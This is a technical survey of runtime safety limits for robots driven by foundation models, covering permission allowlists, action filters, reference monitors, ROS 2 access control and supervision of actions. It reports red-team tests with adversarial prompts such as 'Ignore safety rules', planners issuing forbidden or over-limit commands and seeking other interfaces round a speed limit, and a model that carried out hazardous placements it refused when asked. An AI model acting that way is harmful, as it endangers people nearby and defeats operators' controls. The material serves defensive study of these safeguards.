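# Runtime limits on robots driven by foundation models: permissions, action filters and monitors

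## How a robot foundation-model stack works and where it can be limited

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that plans for a robot, or controls it directly, across many tasks. Conventional industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed and tested in advance. A robot running on a foundation model generates its behaviour as it runs, from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Developers therefore place components between the model and the motors to check, alter or block the model's output while the robot is running. These runtime limits range from a list of permitted functions to an emergency-stop circuit, and what each can prevent depends on where it acts in the chain from instruction to motor.

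### From an instruction to the motors

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Bring me the glass from the shared kitchen." The instruction first goes to a planner, which is a language model or a vision-language model (one that also takes images). The planner also receives a camera image and a list of the robot's functions. It returns a sequence of steps: drive to the kitchen, find the glass, grasp it, drive back, hand it over. Each step is a function call, a structured request such as `grasp(object="glass")`, which other software carries out. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of such systems (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls this level System 2. System 2 is slow. In Hi Robot, one of the systems surveyed, the planner issues a new subtask about once a second, or whenever the user interrupts.

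An ordinary navigation program may be enough to drive the robot to the kitchen. Grasping a glass among other crockery is harder to program by hand, so the call typically starts a vision-language-action (VLA) model. This is a control policy, a learned mapping from observations to robot actions. It takes camera images and a short instruction ("pick up the glass") and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. Qin and colleagues call this level System 1. *Helix*, an announcement by the robot maker Figure, illustrates the gap in speed between levels with a humanoid whose vision-language model runs at 7 to 9 Hz and whose control policy runs at 200 Hz.

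A large VLA model cannot run its whole network afresh for every movement. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the time for one pass at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while a controller running at 50 Hz wants a new command every 20. The usual remedy is the action chunk: the model outputs several future actions at once. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write a chunk as

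$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

where $H$ is the number of actions that the model predicts. The robot executes the first $s$ of them, often about half, before it switches to a new chunk. With $H = 50$ and $s = 25$ at 50 Hz, each chunk covers half a second of motion. In the simplest arrangement the robot takes no new observation into account during that time; *SmolVLA* (2025), which presents a small VLA model for cheap hardware, calls this open-loop operation. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in the interval, whatever else has happened in the kitchen.

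Computing the chunk also takes time. If one pass takes $\delta$ and the controller's step lasts $\Delta t$, the chunk arrives $d = \lfloor \delta/\Delta t \rfloor$ steps after the images it is based on. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports a pass of 80 ms on a desktop graphics card, or four steps at 50 Hz. Black and colleagues cite 321 ms, or sixteen steps, for a version of the older VLA model OpenVLA that its developers had tuned for speed. Some systems start computing the next chunk while the current one is still running, and the two can conflict. Black and colleagues give the example of an old chunk that passes over an obstacle and a new one that passes under it. Jumping from one to the other produces a violent acceleration, and averaging them produces a path that was in neither chunk and leads towards the obstacle. A check on each chunk separately can therefore approve both and still miss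 the command that results from merging them. Black and colleagues' own method fixes the actions that will certainly run before the new chunk is ready and generates the rest to fit.

The low-level controller, Qin and colleagues' System 0, sits below the VLA model. It turns targets for the hand or the joints into motor commands and corrects for the difference between where the arm is and where it should be. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a humanoid system, the VLA model outputs chunks of 100 steps, with 26 control values per step. Separately trained controllers execute the walking and waist commands, and position controllers move the arms, hands and head. Engineers traditionally wrote this level as explicit equations, which made it the best understood part of the robot, but neural networks are starting to replace them. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a System 0 that is a neural network with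 10 million parameters, running at 1,000 Hz in place of 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

The levels can also merge, so that the function call and the motion command are the same message. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, generated commands for a robot's hand directly from images without fine-tuning for the tasks. It completed an average of 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks.

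### Five places for a limit

| Where the limit sits | What the check has to work with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | The function's name, its arguments, who asked | The path of the arm; whether the glass is where the planner placed it |
| Plan | All the steps and their order | Disturbances and contacts during the motion |
| Motion command | The next joint or velocity target and an estimate of the robot's state | The purpose of the motion; what the object is and whose |
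| Running execution | Images, forces and progress over time | Any harm that happens before its signs appear |
| Hardware | Motor current, torque, speed, the stop circuit | The task and the scene |

A request is easiest to read and compare with a rule at the function call. A permission layer is software that decides whether a requested function may run. *ROSClaw* (2026) connects language models to ROS 2, the common open-source middleware for robots. It intercepts every call before it runs, compares it with an allowlist and limits any velocity that the planner commands directly. Some systems attach a capability module to each function that declares its inputs, permissions and risk level. Neither the call nor these declarations describe the robot's motion. After the layer approves `grasp`, a VLA model may produce hundreds of motion commands that the layer never receives.

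A plan contains information that single calls lack, such as the order of actions. Switching on the stove and then leaving the kitchen is hazardous, but a check on each call alone would pass both. But a plan can be inspected only if it has a readable form. Helix's slow model passes a vector of numbers to its fast one, and Qin and colleagues note that such latent interfaces carry more information than text or waypoints but are opaque to monitoring. *HODAgent* (2026) uses a readable interface on a humanoid. Its planner requests a distance or an angle, an adapter validates the request and applies limits specific to that robot, and the motion planner splits the result into bounded pieces.

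At the motion command, an action filter can replace an unsafe command with the nearest one that passes its safety check. The control policy's original command is called the nominal action. Many filters aim to keep the robot within a safe set of states, and barrier functions are a common mathematical tool for this. A filter in a 200 Hz loop has 5 ms per command, which is too little time to query a large language model, so the checks that use the most information about what a motion means are usually too slow to run on every motion. The filter also belongs after the last software that changes the command, because of the problem with merging chunks.

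### Enforcement, verification and the state in which a check fails

The word "policy" has two meanings in this literature. In robot learning, it is the trained mapping from observations to actions. In computer administration, it is a set of rules about who may do what, as in ROSClaw's "safety policy". *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, uses both meanings. Unambiguous terms are "control policy" for the trained mapping and "rule set" for the written permissions and limits.

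A component can apply a rule set by enforcement or by verification. Enforcement blocks or edits a proposed action before it reaches the motors. Verification compares what the robot does, or is about to do, with the rules and reports any breach. A runtime monitor is a form of verification that watches execution and raises an alarm when the robot breaks a rule or looks likely to fail. It prevents harm only if another component acts on the alarm, so a high detection rate is weak evidence of harm avoided unless the robot's reaction time is also known. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of security research on robots with foundation models, criticises present safeguards for reacting to trouble within one layer, since a physical action may be impossible to undo. In Or's enforcement scheme, the check may authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or pass the decision to a person.

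Every check will sometimes crash, lose its network connection or receive incomplete data. When that happens, a fail-open design lets the robot carry on without the check, while a fail-closed design blocks the action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed authorisation gate for robots controlled by language models, fails closed for ordinary tasks. It rejects an action if the mission has expired, required fields are missing, state information is stale or the checker itself has an error. This makes the robot less available, since a faulty clock can stop it from doing ordinary tasks such as fetching a glass. If the authorisation program crashes and the controller then accepts commands directly from the language model, the system has failed open, even if it is documented as fail-closed. To avoid this, AuthGuard-R makes the gate a mandatory part of the path to the motors.

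In industrial safety engineering, "closed" has a settled meaning. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of software agents, summarises it from standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots as a guarantee that a stop command will take effect and that hazardous machinery will default to the state without power. Cutting power works for a robot arm in a cage, but a humanoid whose balance depends on a controller running 1,000 times a second will fall over, and a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan is still holding a hazard. For such cases, AuthGuard-R authorises a small set of emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing dangerous force and returning to a marked safe position. Even a plain stop needs confirmation because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a request to stop does not guarantee that the robot has stopped moving. Certified stops and fallback controllers, which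 are simpler controllers that take over when the main one is not trusted, are meant to address this problem.

### The requirements on a reference monitor

The standard test for an enforcement mechanism comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious and might run any program. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

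- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can change the rules along with everything else.
- The system must always invoke it. If it suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Without that, nobody can know that the other two hold.

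Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended that check when it acted on the user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

Robots can have the same faults. A planner can bypass a speed limit on the usual velocity channel if it can send the same command through another channel, so ROSClaw blocks every interface outside its allowlist. A permission layer is open to tampering if it runs on the same computer as the planner and the planner can write to its files. A language model that judges plans is too large to meet the requirement of small size, however well it scores in tests, while a few lines of code that cap a joint's speed meet it easily.

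Anderson's concept also rests on two assumptions he listed, that the system has identified its users correctly and that its hardware works. A robot's motion filter needs a bigger assumption, that the estimate it uses of where the glass, the counter and the people are is correct. Anderson's monitor didn't need such an estimate because it looked up entries in a table, and those entries were true. The filter can meet all three requirements and still approve a collision if the estimate is wrong.

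### Kinds of safety, and failures without an alarm

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety of such robots into three kinds. Action safety means that the motion stays within physical constraints, so the arm does not hit the cupboard, exceed its joint limits or crush the glass. Decision safety means that the behaviour is appropriate given what the objects are and what is going on. Placing a soft toy on a hot stove is dangerous even if the robot executes the motion flawlessly. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. A robot that fetches the right glass without touching anyone, but darts past people's elbows and makes them flinch, falls short only on this third kind.

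Kim and colleagues use this division to argue that no single mechanism is enough. A collision filter cannot infer when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose a decision gate for plans and an action gate for motion commands, with separate monitors feeding both. Their position paper supports the argument only with worked examples. In the most useful one, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children would stop the robot mid-motion, still holding the pan. If the gate instead passes the hazard to the action gate as a region to avoid, with a clearance of, say, 1.0 metre rather than the 0.3 metres for a collision risk alone, the robot can slow down, go round the child and put the pan somewhere safe.

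A review by Or, who heads the company STATE16, describes a failure that none of these checks catches. In a silent physical failure, the model proposes a harmful action with apparent confidence, no controller rejects it, and the software keeps running normally. The review classes a single decision as such a failure if the runtime authorised the action and either the action was unacceptable in the true state of the world or the available evidence was insufficient to commit to it. Under the second condition, an authorised action counts as a failure even if it happens to turn out well. The robot cannot fully observe the true state, so in general only an investigator or a simulator can apply the first condition.

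His example is a warehouse robot whose route runs past an obstructed view. The distance it needs in order to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

with speed $v$, reaction delay $\tau$, braking deceleration $a$ and a safety margin $m$. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, that comes to 0.95 m. If the obstruction leaves only 0.8 m of reliably clear floor, the robot should not proceed at that speed. Yet the instruction "move to the target pallet" is innocent, so a check on meaning passes it, and a controller that trusts an outdated map finds the path clear. What was missing is a check on whether the robot's picture of the world is good enough for this action.

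### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of deployment and those that developers used for training or calibration. It commonly causes a robot to misperceive its surroundings, or to choose a bad action even when it perceives them correctly. In the kitchen, the robot may encounter a stemmed glass when all the training glasses were tumblers, or it may have to work in low evening light. The user may ask for a task that the training data did not contain, such as rinsing the glass first. A repair may leave the head camera tilted by a few degrees. A robot tuned among adult colleagues may meet a child, and the colleagues change how they behave around the robot once they are used to it.

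The size of the effect varies widely with the model and the kind of change. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered one factor at a time in simulated manipulation tasks. The VLA model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3% of trials with a changed background and 88.7% with changed lighting, but only 56.4% with a changed camera and 31.9% when the robot started in a different pose. The older OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of trials with a changed camera. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared models on four household tasks with real robots. The VLA model π0 had a success rate of about 72% in familiar conditions, which fell by roughly 5% when objects had moved and 13% when the objects were new. The success rate of ACT, a smaller control policy without a pretrained language model, fell from 48% to 5% with new objects.

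Both comparisons date from 2025, and newer training methods help, though unevenly. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a control policy trained on several camera views placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 trials from camera positions absent from its training. The paper's method raised that to 14 of 30, and succeeded in all 30 trials of an easier task with a laptop lid. None of these figures measures harm, since a failed grasp is not necessarily unsafe, but they do show how easily a robot's behaviour can differ from what was tested when conditions change. Such changes can also make the runtime limits less reliable, because a filter depends on its model of the robot's dynamics and a failure detector depends on the runs used to set its threshold.

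### Why the limits sit outside the model as well

Developers also train models to behave safely, which helps. Kim and colleagues object that training creates no boundary between a decision and its execution, so when a trained-in restraint fails in a new situation, nothing stops the robot from acting on the mistake. Catastrophes are also rare in robot training data, so models get little training on the situations where errors do the most harm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) traces the difference in approach to two research traditions. Work on language models has mostly treated safety as a property of the model, while roboticists treat the robot and its surroundings as a single feedback loop and intervene before the system reaches a forbidden state.

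Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, describes a case where a model's trained restraint did not carry over to its actions. He let GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost robot arm and gave it three obviously hazardous instructions: put vitamins in the children's snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's platter, and a knife in the toy basket. The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials without refusing. It succeeded in four and failed in the other eleven because it handled the objects clumsily. When Grover gave the model the same instruction with the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry the instruction out, it declined all 15 times and accepted all 15 harmless controls. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the refusal rate while acting is 0 to 20%. The two prompts also differed in more than the question, so it is uncertain why the model behaved differently.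 Grover asked the question only with recorded images, not in a live control loop.

Asking first takes little effort, but it relies on the model it is meant to restrain. Kim and colleagues raise the same worry about any guardrail built on a foundation model, even one from another company, because models that share training data may share blind spots. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey that sets out criteria for industrial readiness, accordingly recommends several independent safety mechanisms, preferably of different types. A simple limit on speed and range of motion is about as independent of the model as a mechanism can be. Grover's robot had such a limit throughout, but a robot can gently drop a tablet into a snack bowl while staying within the permitted speed and range.

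## Permissions: which robot functions a planner may call

A permission layer needs the planner's request in a form that a simple program can check, such as a typed call. A typed call names one function from a fixed list and gives each argument in a declared format. A program can then look up the name and compare the numbers with limits without interpreting any language, as it would have to for a request like "Go to the kitchen, quickly."

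### The calls a planner can make

A robot that uses ROS 2 runs many small programs, called nodes, that communicate through topics, services and actions. A topic is a named channel that nodes can publish messages on or subscribe to. The topic `/cmd_vel`, for example, carries velocity commands to the wheels. A service answers a single request. An action is a longer job with a goal, such as driving to a position on a map. Nodes also have settings, called parameters. *ROSClaw* gives the planner eight tools that let it publish, subscribe, call a service, send an action goal, read a parameter, write a parameter, list the topics or take a camera image.

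To drive the robot forward, the planner returns a call such as `ros2_publish(topic="/cmd_vel", linear_x=0.5)`. Models often get the format wrong, for instance by putting a word where the speed should be. In ROSClaw's trials, malformed arguments caused 38% of failures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, and 8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### ROSClaw's contract

ROSClaw's developers describe the boundary between model and robot as a contract with four parts:

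$$\mathcal{C} = \langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{L} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the list of typed functions, $\mathcal{O}$ converts the robot's data into a standard observation, $\mathcal{V}$ is the validator and $\mathcal{L}$ is the log.

A discovery node regularly inspects the robot's running software and compiles a list of its topics, services and actions, with the message type of each. ROSClaw puts this list into the planner's prompt together with the speed limits. The planner then receives an observation $o_t$ in a format that stays the same whichever model does the planning. A model that accepts images can get the camera frames directly. For a text-only model, a separate vision-language model turns each frame into a structured description, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The planner proposes a call $u_t$, and the validator computes

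$$(d_t, r_t) = \mathcal{V}(u_t; \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{M})$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the rule set and $\mathcal{M}$ describes what this robot can do. The decision $d_t$ is either "allow" or "block", and $r_t$ is the reason. An allowed call goes on to the robot. After a block, the planner gets the reason back so that it can propose something else.

On the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, the limits were 1.0 m/s for driving and 1.5 rad/s for turning. The validator rejects a velocity command above the limit rather than trimming it. If the planner requests 1.4 m/s, the robot receives no command and the planner has to send a new one, which takes another one to three seconds of model time. Some models also make poor use of the reason given for a rejection. In 19% of all failed trials, the model kept reissuing a blocked command unchanged. The share was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama 4.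 ROSClaw had no automatic cut-off for such loops, though its developers plan to add one.

ROSClaw starts a log entry before it acts on the decision whether to allow a call, so the log includes blocked attempts. Each entry records the time, observation, call, decision and reason, and ROSClaw adds the outcome afterwards. A log of only executed calls would not show how often a model tried something the rules forbid.

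### Discovering a function does not permit it

The discovery node finds whatever the robot's software offers, including functions that nobody meant the planner to use. If discovery granted permission, a technician who installed a new driver would extend the planner's powers without meaning to. ROSClaw therefore treats discovery as information only and takes permissions from a separate allowlist that people write for each robot. On the TurtleBot3 the planner could publish on `/cmd_vel`, send a destination to the navigation software through the action `/navigate_to_pose`, and read the odometry, laser scanner and camera. The allowlist disabled all service calls and parameter writes. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for software agents, also separates visibility from permission. Registering a function makes it visible to the model, and a later step authorises or refuses each call.

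The allowlist also stops the planner from bypassing the speed limit through interfaces other than `/cmd_vel`. The robot might have a second velocity topic for a joystick, a service that runs a prepared manoeuvre, or a parameter that sets the navigation software's top speed. If a user has told the planner to hurry and the validator has refused 1.4 m/s, the planner could easily try the joystick topic next. An allowlist blocks every interface that isn't on it, so ROSClaw's developers don't have to think of each such route in advance.

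The 1.0 m/s speed limit covers direct velocity commands but not navigation goals. ROSClaw checks that the planner may send a navigation goal and logs it, but the robot's speed on the way to the destination depends on how the navigation software is configured.

### How often planners propose forbidden actions

ROSClaw's developers used the validator's log to compare four models on three robots, the TurtleBot3, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1. The TurtleBot3 was tested on all 40 tasks, with ten trials of each. Twenty tasks had a definite goal, such as moving forward one metre, ten were open to interpretation, and ten were adversarial prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules". The prompt given to all the models also told them to obey the limits. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts after which the validator blocked at least one call.

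| Model | TurtleBot3 (100 prompts) | Go2 (50 prompts) | G1 (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% |

On the TurtleBot3, the highest rate of forbidden calls among the models is 4.8 times the lowest. Without Llama 4 the ratio is still 3.4, but the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude is not statistically significant (p = 0.29). When the models broke the speed limit, the median request exceeded it by 22% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for Llama 4. *ROSClaw* presents these figures, which are for models from early 2026, as an illustration of the method, not a lasting ranking. The more durable finding is that replacing one model with another can multiply the number of forbidden calls the permission layer has to catch, even when the layer itself is unchanged.

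The same study compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that also lets a language model call ROS functions. Both used GPT-5.2 and enforced the same limits, and the experimenters varied whether the planner could see them. With the limits hidden, 22% of adversarial prompts led to a blocked call in ROSA and 12% in ROSClaw. With the limits visible, the rates fell to 14% and 9%. Telling the planner its limits is therefore worth doing even when another component enforces them.

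With the limits visible, ROSClaw also completed more of the ordinary tasks than ROSA (84.0% against 75.5%), which its developers attribute to the list of functions and the informative error messages. The evidence that ROSClaw itself reduces forbidden proposals is weaker. The remaining gap, 9% against 14% on 100 prompts each, is the same as the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude, which was not significant.

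No forbidden call reached a robot in any trial. But the study counted a call as forbidden when the validator blocked it, so this result shows only that blocking works, not that the rules catch every harmful call. The rules allow many kinds of movement. When told to "shake and bake", American slang for hurrying up, Claude made the TurtleBot3 swing from side to side and then drive forward at 0.5 m/s, while Gemini drove it in a spiral.

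ROSClaw leaves collision avoidance and workspace limits to other layers, though it includes an optional guard that blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 metres. If the guard runs only when the planner makes a call, as the rest of the validator does, a robot holding a speed of 1.0 m/s travels one to three metres unchecked before the planner's next turn.

### Permission for one call with one set of arguments

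An allowlist restricts which functions a model may call, but not the arguments it passes to them. *ToolFence* (2026), which deals with software agents, gives the example of a function that sends money. Once it is on the list, the model can supply any recipient. Similarly, a robot planner allowed to call `/navigate_to_pose` can choose any destination on the map. *AgentCap* (2026), another system for software agents, addresses this by issuing a token for each approved call. The token covers one action on one resource within one session, and it expires. The rules also consider where an argument came from, so they can permit a payment the user asked for but reject a recipient whose name came from a document the agent had read.

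*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to simulated excavators. The operator issues a mission contract with the permitted skills, dumping areas and numeric limits. When the planner proposes an action, trusted software generates the motion for it. A gateway then issues a single-use lease tied cryptographically to that action, that exact motion, the machine's current state and the current version of the contract. Immediately before the motion starts, the gateway checks all of this again and also checks that no joint is more than about 0.1 radians from the motion's starting position.

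The gateway and several weaker versions were tested on 552 simulated attacks, 504 of which could lead to an unauthorised command. A gate that checked only the format of the call and the mission's limits, roughly what an allowlist with bounds does, let 240 through. Adding a check that the motion was physically feasible did not reduce that number, since dumping a load in the wrong place is as feasible as dumping it in the right place. Another version made every check at approval, but when the motion started it confirmed only that the token was genuine, unexpired and unused. It let 120 through, including cases where the operator had withdrawn permission after approval but before the motion started.

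The complete gateway admitted all 120 legitimate requests and none of the others, with a median delay of 0.5 milliseconds per case. A version with no tolerance for drift, which required an exact match with the approved state, was equally secure but rejected 24 of the 120 legitimate requests because the tool tip had moved by 4 millimetres.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues obtained these results against attacks they designed themselves. They also assume that the attacker cannot reach the actuators directly and that the sensors, clock and motion generator are trustworthy. Permission can also lapse after the motion has begun, so the action needs supervision for as long as it runs.

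### Capability modules in AEROS

A function's name reveals little about what the function needs or how risky it is. A capability module packages a function with that information. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture for robots with installable skills. Each module lists the functions it offers and contains the code that carries them out, called skills, with typed inputs and outputs. It also contains any models and tools the skills use, declares the permissions it requests, and records its version and dependencies. A grasping module might request access to the arm, the gripper and the wrist camera.

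These declarations "do not grant authority by themselves", in the paper's words. The runtime compares them with a rule set that it keeps separate from the skills. The developer of a grasping module cannot know whether a customer will use it in a fenced factory cell or a shared kitchen. Because the rules are separate, the operator can allow fast arm movements in the cell and forbid them in the kitchen without changing the module's code. Before each skill runs, the runtime checks the operator's overrides, the permissions that the module declared, and that skill's risk level and actuators.

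AEROS tested its rule check in a physics simulator with a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. Each of the 100 trials included 18 types of request. Some were valid, and others asked for a forbidden actuator (a knife), a high-risk skill, a skill that did not exist, or a dumpling-making skill while the table-cleaning module was in charge. The runtime blocked every invalid request and accepted every valid one across 1,800 checks, each of which took less than 0.01 milliseconds.

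Qin, Luan and colleagues point out that this result is "deterministic by construction". Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request every time, so the 1,800 checks amount to little more than 18 distinct tests. These tests show that the programmers implemented the rules correctly, but they do not measure how the runtime would handle an unclear case, such as a sharp metal scraper that nobody has listed as a knife, or a low-risk carrying skill applied to a pan of hot oil. The planner in these experiments was also a set of rules, so the runtime was never tested on unexpected requests from a language model.

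The declarations are another weak point, because AEROS can validate and register a module without inspecting its internal logic. Its tools check that the package is complete, its dependencies are consistent and its interfaces are correct, but a skill marked "low risk" can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. In a further experiment, the developers added a module while the system was running, and the planner could use the new skills at once. Somebody would have to review the code of modules from outside suppliers before users could rely on the risk labels, and AEROS leaves trust between suppliers and users to future work. A module whose code sends commands straight to the motors would also bypass the check on function calls. Preventing that requires control over the communication between programs.

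### Access control inside ROS 2

ROSClaw's validator checks only the calls that pass through it. In an ordinary ROS 2 system, any program on the same network can move the wheels by publishing on `/cmd_vel`. ROS 2 can prevent this because it normally sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard with a security extension called DDS Security. SROS2 is the set of ROS 2 features and tools for using that extension.

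Each participant, usually a process, first gets an identity, which consists of a private key and a certificate signed by a trusted authority (Fazzari 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). The participant also needs two signed files. The governance file sets the protection for the whole network, such as whether to encrypt messages, and the permissions file lists what this participant may do. A process cannot give itself new rights by editing its permissions file, because the signature would no longer match.

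The permissions file sets rules for named channels. *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) describes separate rights for publishing and subscribing to a topic, requesting and providing a service, and calling and executing an action. The file marks each right "allow" or "deny". A participant has only the rights that the file explicitly allows, and a "deny" overrides an "allow". The tutorial *Setting access controls* in the ROS 2 documentation demonstrates this with a node that may publish application messages only on a topic called `chatter`. The node fails to launch if it is started with the topic renamed.

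On a robot driven by a language model, the program that relays the planner's calls could be allowed to read the cameras and send navigation goals but not to publish on the joystick topic. Because this check is part of the transport, it comes closer than a separate validator to meeting Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the checking mechanism.

According to the ROS 2 documentation, security is off by default. Even with security on, a process whose certificates are missing will start without protection unless the developer has selected strict enforcement. Protected processes will not communicate with it, so it cannot command a protected motor driver, but two unprotected processes can still exchange messages.

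Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, secured a TurtleBot3 and its navigation software and ran into two further difficulties. First, nodes that share a process also share one set of permissions, so a planner's interface that runs in the same process as the motor driver gets the driver's rights. Second, the rules were hard to write. SROS2 can generate them from a snapshot of a running robot, but the snapshot easily misses brief events such as service calls. Developers then have to run the robot with the rules in force, see what fails and add the missing rights. Rules made this way reflect what the software does, which may be more than it should be able to do. Wildcards save effort, but White and Fazzari advise caution because a pattern can match more channels than its author intended.

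Keys and certificates also need to be managed securely. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the stores that hold them among the parts an attacker can still target when ROS 2's security is on. Another survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), cites 2022 research in which a compromised node kept its access after the operator revoked its certificate.

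Even a perfect configuration does not check the content of messages. The rules can restrict which topics a process may use, but not the values in its messages. A process that may publish on `/cmd_vel` can command 0.1 m/s or 10 m/s, whether or not someone is standing in front of the robot. Encryption and signatures ensure that the command arrives as sent, but they do not catch a planner's mistakes.

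### One request through both levels

Suppose a TurtleBot3 runs ROSClaw with the rule set from the experiments, and its owner has also turned on strict ROS 2 security. A user tells it, "Hurry to the kitchen and see if my glass is there."

The planner first tries to publish a forward speed of 1.4 m/s on `/cmd_vel`. The topic is on ROSClaw's allowlist, but the speed is above the 1.0 m/s limit, so ROSClaw blocks the call and returns the reason. The message never reaches ROS 2's access control, which would have allowed it because ROSClaw's process has the right to publish on that topic. The planner next tries to raise the navigation software's speed limit by writing a parameter, but ROSClaw blocks this too because the rule set disables parameter writes. The planner then sends the kitchen's coordinates to `/navigate_to_pose`. ROSClaw allows the call, DDS confirms that the process may use this action,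 and the robot sets off at whatever speed its navigation software permits.

Meanwhile, a faulty music app on the same robot tries to publish on `/cmd_vel`. ROSClaw can't stop the app's messages because they don't pass through its validator. ROS 2's access control keeps them from reaching the wheels, since the app's permissions file doesn't allow it to publish on that topic.

This protection has a gap if the planner's calls reach the robot through a bridge, a program that relays messages from a web connection into ROS 2, as they did in ROSClaw's experiments. DDS authenticates the bridge but not the clients connected to it. If the music app can connect to the bridge, it can publish on `/cmd_vel` with the bridge's permissions, so the bridge has to authenticate its own clients and accept only ROSClaw.

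Neither level checks whether the destination is a good one. If the planner takes the coordinates from an outdated map and they now lie beyond the top of a staircase, ROSClaw still allows the call because the action is permitted and its arguments have the correct types, and DDS allows it because the process has the right to make it. Whether the robot stops at the stairs then depends on its navigation software and sensors.

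## Supervising a permitted action until it ends

A robot requests permission to grasp a glass in an empty kitchen, and the permission layer correctly allows it. While the arm is reaching, someone walks in and puts a hand on the counter beside the glass. A check that runs only before execution cannot slow the arm down. The single-use lease of Heydari Shahna and colleagues nearly eliminates the delay between approval and start, but the motion still takes several seconds, and a drive across a building can take minutes. Throughout the action, the runtime has to detect when the conditions for approval no longer hold, and it needs a safe way to interrupt a half-finished motion.

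### One fetch task from admission to log

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) extend the capability modules of their AEROS architecture with a runtime that supervises each action from request to finish. Every module, such as the grasping module they use as an example, has a manifest, a short file that software can read.

| Field | Entry for `grasp_object` | Use |
|---|---|---|
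| Preconditions | Object visible, arm ready | The grasp may start only if both hold |
| Postcondition | Object secured | If this is false at the end, the grasp has failed |
| Permissions | Manipulation | The runtime compares them with the rule set |
| Risk | Medium | Near people, the grasp may need a person's approval |
| Rollback | Release and retract | The way to undo a failed grasp |
| Environment | Simulation, or a real robot with a guard | The settings in which the module may run |

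Suppose a mobile robot with an arm has to fetch an object from a workspace that it shares with people. The planner proposes four modules, for navigation, finding the object, grasping and transport. Admission determines whether the planner may use each module in this setting. A rule check then examines each call and its arguments, and either allows the call, modifies it, denies it or escalates it to a person. Navigation and object finding pass unchanged. The check modifies the grasp, lowering its force and speed because people are around. ROSClaw, by contrast, rejects a call that exceeds a limit and leaves the planner to try again.

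Once the grasp starts, a runtime monitor called the watcher tracks its progress, duration, number of retries, controller status, safety readings and changes in the surroundings. The runtime can let the action continue, pause it, stop it, roll it back or hand the decision to a person. In the example, a person enters the zone around the robot, so the runtime pauses the arm, brings in a human supervisor and resumes once the area is clear. If the grip then becomes unstable, a recovery manager runs a routine that repositions the object safely. The log records the original request, the reduced force, the pause, the repositioning and the outcome.

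Rollback is harder for a robot than for ordinary software, which can often cancel a transaction as if it had never happened. A robot has to undo a physical change by moving again. "Release and retract" is a sensible response to a failed grasp while a glass is still on the counter, but once the arm has lifted the glass, the same routine drops it. A single rollback entry in a manifest is therefore not enough, and the recovery manager must also account for how far the action has progressed.

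### Results in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested the framework in simulation with an arm on a mobile base, running 1,000 trials for each of six methods. Half of the trials contained an attempt at an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone or handling a restricted object. In the other half, the simulator injected one of six equally likely problems during execution: excessive force, excessive speed, too many retries, a failed postcondition, a zone violation or a person coming close. A separate experiment injected recoverable failures, such as a missed grasp or a blocked path.

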